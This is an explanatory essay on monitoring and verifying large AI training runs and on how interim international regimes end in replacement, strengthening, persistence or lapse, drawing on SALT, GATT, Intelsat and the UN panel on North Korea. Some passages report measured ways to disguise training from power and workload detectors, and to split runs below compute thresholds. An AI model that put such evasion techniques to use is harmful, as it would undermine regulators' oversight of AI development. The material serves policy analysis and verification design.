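# Interim monitoring of large AI training runs: how weak regimes are replaced, strengthened or left in place

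## Large AI training runs and how they can be monitored

Monitoring large AI training runs means collecting information about who carries out the computations that produce the most capable AI models, where, and on what scale. Some governments already ask developers for part of this information. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would require far more, often drawing on the example of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections. A first monitoring regime, national or international, would probably be weak, and its founders would probably call it temporary, largely because of how AI models are made and how little outsiders can yet find out about the process.

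An AI model of the current kind is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers or substantially improves them. At each step, the chips pass a batch of examples through the model, trace the errors back to the parameters responsible, and adjust those parameters a little. A large run repeats this step for weeks or months. Using a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide the work among tens of thousands. The chips must then keep exchanging results, and no step can finish until the slowest chip has finished (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*). Developers therefore prefer to keep the chips close together, on very fast connections.

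A building full of such chips is hard to overlook because it uses so much power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of measure, draw about 10 megawatts (MW). The largest site in November 2026 had about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

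"Compute" refers both to chips and to the amount of calculation they do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the standard case for regulating it: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, and anyone can count it. These points apply less well to data and algorithms. Compute also has few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and that one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing them. This is why compute is compared with strategic materials such as uranium, where a state that controls a few points of supply can keep account of nearly everything downstream. The comparison is imperfect because the same data centre may train a model one month and serve ordinary customers the next. Ansari also warns that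 the concentration of chipmaking may not last, since China is spending heavily to end its own dependence.

### Counting a training run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes, and the unit is the FLOP, one such operation. Take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is roughly the rate of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose that they achieve 40% of their maximum. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

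100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. The example run uses about thirty times the lower threshold and three times the higher one. It passes 10²⁵ before the end of the third day and 10²⁶ on the twenty-ninth. A cluster a tenth of the size, drawing about 10 MW, would also pass 10²⁵ within a month.

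Utilisation is hard to verify. A developer who reports 30% instead of 40% lowers the calculated total compute by a quarter. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates of the run can set an upper limit on the total, but cannot tell how much less the run used.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose two states agree that neither will allow a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without telling the other. In one of them, the operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips has declared that the site only answers users' requests, but a meter there records forty days of the power use pattern that training produces. Collecting this record is monitoring, whether or not an agreement exists. Verification is using the record to judge whether the state has complied. Analysts compare it with the declaration, calculate that such a cluster could have passed the limit on the twenty-ninth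 day, rule out other explanations and conclude that the state has broken the rule. Enforcement is the response to that finding, such as fining the company or halting deliveries of chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A verifier must check that the declared uses of compute are what the operator claims, and that there are no undeclared uses. A method can be very good at the first task without helping with the second.

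### Methods, from the least to the most intrusive

The least intrusive method is to ask developers to report that a run is planned or finished, with its size and perhaps its safety measures. These reports contain what the developer chooses to disclose, and the developer calculates the figures. Reporting works, at least administratively, and governments were using it by 2026. But Ansari compared arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that all of them relied on self-reported compute and none had an independent technical means of checking it. Cloud companies can supply a second account, because they already record chip-hours and power for billing. However, each company knows only about its own customers, and a developer that owns its chips has no cloud company to report on it.

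Chip accounting relies less on trust. A register tracks each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre, so it can show who has enough chips for a large run, but not what they use them for. Ansari judges that such a register would need engineering work but no new research. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working as an outsider without a register, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had identified the sites of only 15%, in a search confined to large facilities. They think that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of the size in the example.

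Satellite images can help identify large data centres, chiefly by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building, whereas a 1 MW site can use the same cooling units as a hotel or supermarket. In the one open test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips is well within the size range that satellite detection misses, but it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten months.

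Electricity totals have a different weakness, because climate simulation also uses a great deal of power. A meter that takes several readings a second can identify training more reliably. During training, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second, and this beat appears in the supply to the whole building. The beat drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so Kimpson and colleagues tracked it with a method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They report that it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a false alarm in 1% of cases. They then tested eight ways of hiding training. The most effective, extreme variation in the work done at each step, hid training in up to 73% of the samples, but a full day of observation still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small trials, an operator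 using this disguise needed roughly two to four times the compute for the same result. These figures come from simulated data centres. Other loads with a similar beat also set off the detector, and nobody had yet demonstrated the method at a real site with many chips.

Workload logs, kept inside the operator's systems, record which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. An operator can use them to show that its declared jobs take up so many chip-hours that too few remain for a forbidden run, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) call compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A verifier can test the log by rerunning a sample of the jobs, but this requires a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart concede is "a tall order". Software can also classify jobs from the chips' own readings of power, memory use and so on. Rahman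 and Tajdari (2026) did this with 98% accuracy on average, but 43% against the cleverest disguise they tried. A more basic problem, according to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, is that the operator's software takes the readings, so the operator can invent them or replay old ones from permitted jobs. As of 2026, logs were ready for little beyond monitoring companies that cooperate.

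On-site inspection is an old method. Inspectors count the chips, check the count against the register and leave cameras to ensure that none go missing. Scher and Thiergart say that states could begin at once, and Ansari rates inspection as deployable. However, counting chips does not reveal what they are computing, and visits are laborious and intermittent. Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers help answer the questions that inspection leaves open. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready for use but of uncertain value against a state, because their value depends on how many people know what it is doing and how loyal those people are.

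The most intrusive monitoring methods use devices that check what the chips compute. One such device is a probe on an individual chip's power cable. In laboratory tests on a single Nvidia H200, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second power traces as the chip ran seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy. Training is distinguishable mainly by the parameter update, a step that inference lacks. On the same chip, they also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A detector given no prior examples of the disguise it was tested on still caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four. The fourth disguise, which spreads small updates among long stretches of inference, escaped detection more often until Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule for the brief dip in power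 that each update causes.

Network taps are a second approach, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one for the link between a data centre and the outside world. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how a complete system might work. The tap copies the traffic and sends the verifier only a hash, a short code that is practically unique to the data but does not reveal it. The operator keeps the originals. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to machines in a sealed room on the site, which repeat the computation and release only a verdict. Training is harder to cover than inference, because most of its traffic never leaves the cluster. The system was still a design in 2026, and a tap cannot find undeclared data centres.

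A third possibility is to build the meter into the chip. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, because Nvidia intended them for finding faults and software can access them. He cites an estimate that purpose-built mechanisms would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

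### What a FLOP count misses

All of these methods measure or locate compute, which is only a proxy for what a model can do. Newer techniques let chips exchange results much less often, which makes it easier to train a model across distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that the sites in one such run synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this approach can keep pace with the largest runs. If it can, a developer could spread a run over many sites, each too small for satellites to pick out. A developer could also use a cruder method and report one large run as many smaller ones. A study from the research institute RAND observed that a run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP could pass as 58 separate runs of 10²².

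The other part is capability gained after the main run. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to teach a smaller one that stays under the threshold. Or it can let a finished model work longer on each problem, which improves the answers without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of existing thresholds, found none that imposed a duty based on inference, the running of a trained model. It concludes that a training threshold is a useful first screen for models that deserve a closer look. That seems about right, though better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time.

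### Why a first regime would probably be weak

In 2026, the working methods for monitoring training runs were reports, satellite images, inspections and interviews. Methods that could show a distrustful rival what a cluster was computing existed only as simulations, laboratory results and designs. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the short term. They argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so states with enough political will could verify a good deal almost immediately.

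Access is what states will be most reluctant to give. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security: the openness that proves compliance may also expose a company's models or a military's plans. No government would lightly let an inspector from a rival power stand beside machines that hold the parameters of a leading model. Technology is supposed to remove this obstacle by revealing only whether a state has complied, but neither side will trust a chip that the other has made. *A system overview* points out that specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. The paper therefore proposes that each side use its own devices to check the other's.

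Even a good device would produce ambiguous results. A hash mismatch may result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will wreck the agreement, but if it excuses them all, a state can cheat and blame an error. The two sides need an agreed procedure for telling these cases apart, and they can learn which errors are common only by running the system. Imperfect monitoring may still deter cheating, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid detection every time. But governments that want something in place soon would have to begin with declarations, a register of chips and whatever visits they are willing to allow.

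## What makes a monitoring regime interim

An AI monitoring regime made up of declarations, a chip register and a few agreed visits might last two years or fifty, whatever its founders call it. Governments began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) "provisionally" in 1948 and were still doing so when the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995. Judging whether a monitoring regime is interim, and how long it might last, therefore requires looking at its terms rather than its label.

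An interim regime is a set of rules, with a body to apply them, whose founders have stated that something else will follow. The rules must already be in operation, so a plan for a future inspectorate does not count. The founders must also have said so in the agreement itself or in official statements made alongside it. A minister's private hope that a weak body will grow is not enough, because other governments cannot hold the founders to it.

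Whether a regime is interim is separate from how much it demands of its members. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that states sometimes accept a treaty without an end date because it is so vague that it asks little of them. Her example is the convention against racial discrimination. She thinks a series of coffee agreements, each lasting only a few years, arguably bound their members more deeply.

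An interim regime also differs from a pilot, which tests a method, usually on volunteers. If the operators of one data centre tried out a power meter and then removed it, they would have broken no promise. A pause differs because it temporarily limits the activity itself. States could halt large training runs for six months without planning anything afterwards, or monitor such runs for years without halting any. A permanent regime under review continues until somebody changes it, and nobody has promised a successor. Preparatory commissions, which do the groundwork for a treaty body until the treaty enters into force, count as interim.

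### Four outcomes and two kinds of entrenchment

Suppose ten states open an office to keep a register of AI chips. They give it five years and commit to negotiating a treaty with inspections in the meantime. If they conclude the treaty, open a new inspectorate and close the office, the outcome is replacement. If they give the office its own inspectors and a permanent charter, they have strengthened it in place. If they never conclude the treaty and the office keeps collecting declarations after the five years are up, the outcome is persistence. If they let the office close and nothing as strong follows, the outcome is lapse. The outcome can change over time, since a regime can persist for decades before its members strengthen it.

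An interim regime is entrenched when it has become hard to remove. Entrenchment can help a stronger regime, since a new inspectorate could use the existing chip register as its baseline instead of compiling a new one. It can also obstruct a stronger regime if companies that are used to declarations argue that declarations are sufficient. A weak regime's persistence does not prove obstruction. It may survive only because its members cannot agree on anything better, in which case removing it would not bring a better regime any closer. Evidence of obstruction would be a government or company citing the existing regime as a reason to refuse a stronger one.

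### The terms that matter

An expiry date ends the interim regime, while a deadline for a successor requires its members to produce a replacement. An agreement can have either or both, and this choice affects who has an incentive to delay. A state that likes the interim terms has little reason to hurry if they continue until a successor is ready, but it risks losing them by delaying if they expire on a fixed date.

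The default rule determines what happens if the deadline passes without an agreement, and so what a veto can achieve. Suppose any one of a council's five members can block a decision, and one of them dislikes the regime. If the regime ends unless the council renews it, that member can end it alone by blocking renewal. If it continues unless the council abolishes it, that member cannot end it alone, because any supporter among the other four can block abolition.

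The negotiators of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made continuation the default, which was unusual. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* explains that the treaty required a decision on its future in the mid-1990s, twenty-five years after it entered into force. Under Article X, a conference would then decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The conference did not have the option of ending it. In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent. If renewal had required every party's consent, a single dissatisfied state could have demanded major concessions in return.

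Staff and data receive less attention in treaty texts, although a successor depends on both. Governments would probably submit chip declarations, which would contain commercial and military secrets, to a named body for a stated purpose. Unless the first agreement allowed that body to pass the declarations on, its successor might have to ask every state again. Experienced staff also leave if their contracts end a year before the new body opens.

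### Why states choose short terms

Governments often commit to international agreements for a fixed term rather than permanently. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos reports that over 80% of economic agreements in a random sample had a fixed term, as did just over half of environmental ones. Her explanation, first set out in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), is that states often cannot know in advance how an agreement will divide the benefits between them. A fixed term lets them sign anyway, learn from experience how the benefits are divided, and then renegotiate.

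An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Two states expect an agreement to bring them 100 units of benefit a year between them. They know that one will get 80 and the other 20, but not which. Each therefore expects 50 on average, but a cautious state values the gamble at less than that. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of the benefit, a common way to represent caution, the gamble is worth as much to it as a certain

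((√80 + √20) / 2)² = 45

It would therefore give up to 5 units a year for the right to renegotiate an even split. If the possible shares were 60 and 40, the same calculation would give about 49.5, so renegotiation would be worth half a unit, and the effort of the talks might outweigh that gain. A short term is therefore more valuable when the future shares are more uncertain.

Noise, as Koremenos calls it, has the opposite effect. Suppose other events also influence the results, so the two states cannot tell how much of the imbalance the agreement caused and correct only half of it. They are left with 65 and 35, which a cautious state values at 48.8, and the right to renegotiate is now worth only 3.8. An AI regime would face both conditions. Nobody knows how many secrets a developer would lose through declarations, or which country a compute threshold would burden most, and this favours a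 short first term. But algorithms and chips change so quickly that after two years it might be hard to tell which effects came from the regime.

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested the argument on a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. States chose fixed terms more often where uncertainty was greater and where they were more averse to risk, and less often where such terms were burdensome. For her working paper *The Continent of International Law* (2009), one group of coders identified the problem each agreement was meant to solve and a different group recorded its clauses, so that knowing the clauses would not influence how the problem was judged. Of the 145 agreements in that version, 66% involved serious uncertainty about future conditions, as did 68% of the security agreements. By 2019 the sample had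 grown to 234 agreements, dating from 1925 to 2004.

These data show when states choose short terms, but not whether short agreements lead to stronger ones, which matters more for an interim regime. The coffee agreements are better evidence on that question. In 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African producers with growing harvests wanted room to expand. A limited term let both sides sign, and their governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%, and the system survived. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson 2018) also links renegotiation to learning, as states reopen investment treaties after they find out what their commitments mean legally and politically.

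Two objections are relevant to AI. In the 2001 model, renegotiation reflects what the parties have learned, not a change in their bargaining power. But a state that had pulled ahead in AI during the first term could use the expiry date to demand better terms, or leave. *Design in Context* (2014) argues that theories of this kind overlook earlier agreements between the same partners. An interim regime is such an agreement, and by the time its members negotiate the successor, they have habits, staff and grievances from the first one.

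A more immediate attraction of short terms is that they can speed up negotiation, though the resulting agreement may not last. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a time limit took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or with an otherwise short life. The time limit probably does not account for the whole difference, because easy subjects may produce agreements that are both quick to negotiate and short-lived. It plausibly accounts for some of it, because negotiators fight harder over terms they expect to live with for longer.

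### From SALT I to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their Interim Agreement on strategic missiles in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It barred both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and limited submarine missile launchers to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. According to the text in FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), it would last five years "unless replaced earlier by an agreement on more complete measures". Both governments committed to keep negotiating. The text did not provide for renewal, so by default the agreement would lapse at the end of its term.

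The head of the American delegation warned that if no fuller agreement came within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the two governments had signed on the same day as the interim agreement to limit missile defences. The negotiators also left several disputes for later. They could not agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, and the Americans dropped their demand for a written ban on mobile launchers to get the deal signed. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* describes the limits that remained as modest.

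Under SALT I, neither side had to admit inspectors. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reproduces a State Department account of intensive research into how to verify such agreements without entering the other side's territory. Each side relied on its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other side's or hide missiles from them. This worked because the agreement limited the number of launchers, and a missile silo is large, fixed and visible from space.

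The five-year term ended in October 1977 with no successor agreement. Leonid Brezhnev and Gerald Ford had agreed on common ceilings at Vladivostok in 1974, but the talks then stalled, and Jimmy Carter tried and failed to secure deeper cuts in March 1977. The limits were due to lapse, but each government announced that it would keep to them as long as the other did. A default rule matters less when both parties prefer the old limits to none and can check each other's compliance without the treaty. An AI monitoring body that relied on access to data centres would be in a worse position, because its access would end with the agreement.

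Later treaties added to the methods of checking.

| Agreement | Term | How each side checked the other | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Five years | National technical means; no interference or deliberate concealment | Expired in 1977; both sides kept to the limits |
| SALT II, signed 1979, never ratified | To the end of 1985 | The same, with an agreed database, counting rules and limits on encrypting signals from missile tests | The United States abandoned the limits in 1986 |
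| START I, signed 1991, in force 1994 | Fifteen years, with five-year extensions possible | Detailed data exchanges, twelve kinds of inspection and resident monitors at missile plants | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START, signed 2010, in force 2011 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Up to eighteen inspections a year, regular data exchanges and an identifying number for each missile and bomber | Expired in February 2026 |

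The largest change was access to territory. Satellites were enough for counting silos, but limits on warheads required someone to look at missiles close up. Under New START, inspectors chose a missile at a base and counted the warheads on it. The Soviet Union first accepted regular on-site inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, fifteen years after SALT I. Mikhail Gorbachev's change of policy explains that step better than anything in the 1972 text. The Interim Agreement did contribute to the stronger settlement in a limited way, because every later treaty in the table includes its rule against interfering with national technical means.

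The much stronger treaties that replaced the 1972 interim agreement also had expiry dates. When START I expired, inspections stopped for fourteen months until New START entered into force. They stopped again in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the main limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The United States did not accept before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. With no successor ready, both countries went back to checking each other's strategic forces by the methods of 1972, but without the treaty promise not to interfere with those methods.

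### GATT's provisional half-century

GATT was supposed to be a stopgap until the International Trade Organization (ITO) opened. Fifty-three states signed the ITO's charter in Havana in March 1948, but the United States Congress never approved it, and the Truman administration stopped seeking approval in 1950. Meanwhile, governments had begun to apply GATT's rules under a Protocol of Provisional Application. The protocol was weak in a way that suited governments, because they had to follow the rules in Part II, which covered most trade practices other than tariffs, only as far as their existing laws allowed. Any of them could also leave on sixty days' notice.

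The negotiators had considered what to do if the ITO was not created. Under Article XXIX, if the Havana charter was not in force by the end of September 1949, they would meet before the end of the year to decide whether to amend, supplement or maintain GATT. The article did not require them to agree, and because GATT had no expiry date, it could continue without a decision.

GATT lasted forty-seven years. Its staff formally belonged to the Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization, a preparatory commission for an organisation that never existed. Membership grew from 23 governments to 128, and they negotiated eight rounds of trade agreements, so GATT's provisional status did not stop it from doing serious work. But that status did leave some faults in place, such as a dispute procedure in which a panel's ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the losing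 government.

The WTO's founders reversed that default, so a ruling took effect unless every member rejected it, including the government that had won. They also dropped the exemption for old laws and required members to accept nearly the whole package of agreements. Since they kept GATT's rules and staff, the outcome counts as strengthening in place, after GATT had persisted for a very long time. It is less clear that GATT had prevented something better. Congress would probably have objected to the ITO even without GATT. Still, governments could wait because a tolerable arrangement was already in operation.

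### Intelsat's promise to renegotiate

The founders of Intelsat, the international body that owned the first worldwide satellite communications system, put more effort into getting from the interim arrangement to the final one. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells the history. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that heavily favoured the Americans. The United States held 60.1% of the votes, and the rules for admitting new members kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. The Europeans had little choice, because they could not yet build a rival system. In return for signing quickly, they got a commitment to negotiate definitive terms later.

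That commitment required the governing committee to report on the options for a permanent arrangement by 1 January 1969, and the committee did so in December 1968. It also required the United States to convene a conference, which opened in February 1969. Delegates then spent more than two years on the text, helped by a compromise from Japan and Australia. At the final session in 1971, any change to the parts still in dispute needed a two-thirds majority. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date of 1 January 1970. Satellite service did not suffer, because the 1964 terms kept the interim arrangements in force until the definitive ones replaced them.

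This default gave the Americans a strong reason to stall, because delay prolonged their control. Yet they accepted a cap of 40% on their votes and let COMSAT's management role pass to Intelsat itself by 1979. They had expected from the start to make concessions. They also wanted other countries to join, build ground stations and stay out of any Soviet system, all of which required some consent. The deadlines helped by forcing the parties to take up the question, but the Americans' interest in keeping their partners seems to have mattered more.

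Intelsat counts as strengthening in place because its satellites and membership carried over to a permanent organisation. The new arrangement was not stronger in every respect, since the interim terms had ruled out separate regional systems and the definitive agreements included a procedure for setting them up.

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable humans at nearly all economically useful mental work. It has since developed the idea into *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which includes draft treaty text and tries to avoid locking in major decisions. Forethought prefers interim terms because, as it argues in the note *AGI and World Government*, the first such project might in effect become a world government if AI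 advances very rapidly. The founders would then be deciding far more than they realised, so Forethought argues that they should set a time limit and leave the final arrangements until later.

The argument applies less directly to monitoring. Intelsat's members received telephone and television links, a return on their capital and free access to its inventions, and they would have lost all of this by leaving. A monitoring office would reassure its members about each other, but they would have to give up some secrecy. Forethought also concedes that the stakes and the military uses are greater with AGI than with communications satellites. A government in the position of the United States in 1964, but with a large lead in AI, might be much less willing to give up control on the agreed date. The timetable is the part worth borrowing, because it requires a named body to report by one date and a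 named government then to call a conference.

### The panel on North Korea

The United Nations panel of experts on North Korea was temporary but not interim under this definition, because nobody had promised that anything would follow it. The Security Council created it in 2009, for one year, to investigate breaches of the sanctions on the country's weapons programmes, and then renewed it every year. The
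panel shows what a default rule can do when there is no plan for a successor.

Each renewal needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia voted against, so the panel closed at the end of April. Russia was itself under scrutiny, because the panel had been reporting on North Korean arms shipments to Russia.

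The sanctions themselves are still in force because the Council set no end date for them. Lifting them would require a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia had also asked for an expiry date on the sanctions, which would have let it end them the same way, by vetoing their renewal.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the UN panel's work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can publish such findings without the agreement of Russian or Chinese experts, who had sat on the panel. But it has no mandate from the Security Council, which called on states to give the panel information and has not done so for the team. The formal authority for the monitoring has therefore lapsed, although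 much of the monitoring continues.

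## What gives a monitoring body its powers and makes it effective

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team can publish its findings about North Korea freely, but it cannot enter the country or punish anyone for the trade it uncovers. A monitoring body can therefore be strong in some respects and weak in others. Its founders can separately grant or withhold five kinds of power: a right to information, access to sites, authority to judge whether a party has complied, means of responding to a breach, and money and staff independent of the parties it monitors.

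A right to information lets the body require the parties to declare certain facts and answer questions about them. A regulator that receives compute figures from developers but cannot check them has little more than this right.

Access, the right to go and look, can be both deep and very narrow. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They checked what left through the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

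Authority to judge determines whose interpretation of the evidence counts. GATT's panels lacked it because the losing government could block their rulings. An agreement can make judging easier by treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, an option Baker and colleagues mention. Inspectors then don't have to prove what was in the places they were not allowed to see.

A monitoring body usually relies on others to act on what it finds. The IAEA, for example, can report a state to the Security Council over its compliance with safeguards, but the Council decides how to respond.

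Funding and staffing may be the hardest part of an AI monitoring body to get right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. The same number of AI inspectors would cost $8 million to $13 million a year at IAEA and OPCW rates, and at least $50 million at industry rates. The larger sum is small beside the price of a big data centre, but an international body would struggle to pay its inspectors several times what it pays its director. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people. Borrowing engineers from companies or governments would be cheaper, but those engineers would also have their home employer's interests to consider.

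### Detecting a breach in time

A monitoring body is effective to the extent that it is likely to detect a breach in time for somebody to act on it. The training run in the earlier example uses 100,000 chips for 90 days and passes the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on the twenty-ninth day. If inspectors visit the site on one day, picked at random from a 180-day period that contains the whole run, they have a 50% chance of arriving while the run is under way but only a 16% chance of arriving before it passes the limit. After the run ends, the developer can copy the model's parameters and hide them, and discovering the breach later does not remove those copies.

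Inspectors will rarely be able to visit every site, so they have to take a sample. Suppose operators have declared N sites, r of them are in breach, and inspectors choose n at random. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n sites out of N, and C(N − r, n) of those choices miss every site in breach. The chance of visiting at least one of them is therefore

1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

If 2 of 200 declared sites are in breach and inspectors visit 40 at random, they have a 36% chance of visiting at least one of the two, because the probability of missing both is (160/200) × (159/199), or 64%. If they visit 100 sites, the chance rises to 75%, and they would have to visit 137 to reach 90%.

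If inspectors recognise a breach only half the time when they visit a site, those 40 visits give a 19% chance of detection. Better information can improve the chance of reaching a site in breach more than extra visits can. If power records allowed the inspectors to rule out 120 of the 200 sites correctly, 40 visits among the remaining 80 would give a 75% chance of reaching a site in breach, the same as 100 random visits across all 200. Visiting a fresh sample of 40 every year would also raise the chance from 36% to 74% over three years. That may be good enough for finding a hidden stock of chips, which would still be there in later years, but a 90-day training run would end long before the three years were up.

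The formula does not apply to undeclared sites, because N counts only the sites that operators have declared. If both breaches take place in an unreported building, r is zero, and inspectors have no chance of visiting a site in breach even if they inspect all 200. Baker and colleagues distinguish unreported work at a known data centre, which inspectors can look for, from work at a hidden one or on chips scattered among many places. To find hidden or scattered work, a monitoring body needs satellite images, chip registers, intelligence or informants. It cannot calculate its chance of success, because it does not know how many hidden sites there are or where to draw its sample from.

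### Why states resist being open

More access would improve these odds, and inspections cost far less than an arms race. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states do not agree to more inspections because of the same trade-off between transparency and security that Harack and colleagues describe for AI. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns things that would help an attacker, such as how well the guards protect it and what condition the other forces are in.

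Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other watches it and can respond with force or by arming too. Under a deal, the watching state makes concessions and withdraws them if it discovers a breach. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to later payoffs, the deal can deter cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the extra value the deal creates, which is the most the watching state can offer and later withdraw. G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheat's expected loss. It loses the concessions if it succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if monitoring catches it first. The right side is its expected gain.

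With invented values of 20 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, monitoring has to catch at least 17% of unfinished attempts if an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period. If that chance is 20%, monitoring has to catch at least 44%. Faster arming therefore requires closer monitoring. This is a problem for rules on AI, because a developer with enough chips can finish a forbidden run in months.

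This gives a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, above which the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or race ahead than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if monitoring revealed only whether a state had complied, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

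The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the argument well. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction, and the great powers agreed limits on battleships without inspections. They never agreed limits on aircraft or armies. A factory could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. British ministers feared that inspectors would discover Britain's shortage of supplies, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

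Better inspection design changed the outcome of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants on those terms. From 1986 it asked for access to only one production facility, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type but revealed nothing about other missiles. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. Both governments accepted that inspectors might miss some violations.

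A large AI data centre is slow to build and hard to hide, like a battleship, but it can switch tasks as quickly as an interwar aircraft factory could switch products. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want to limit a technology's valuable civilian uses to control its military ones.

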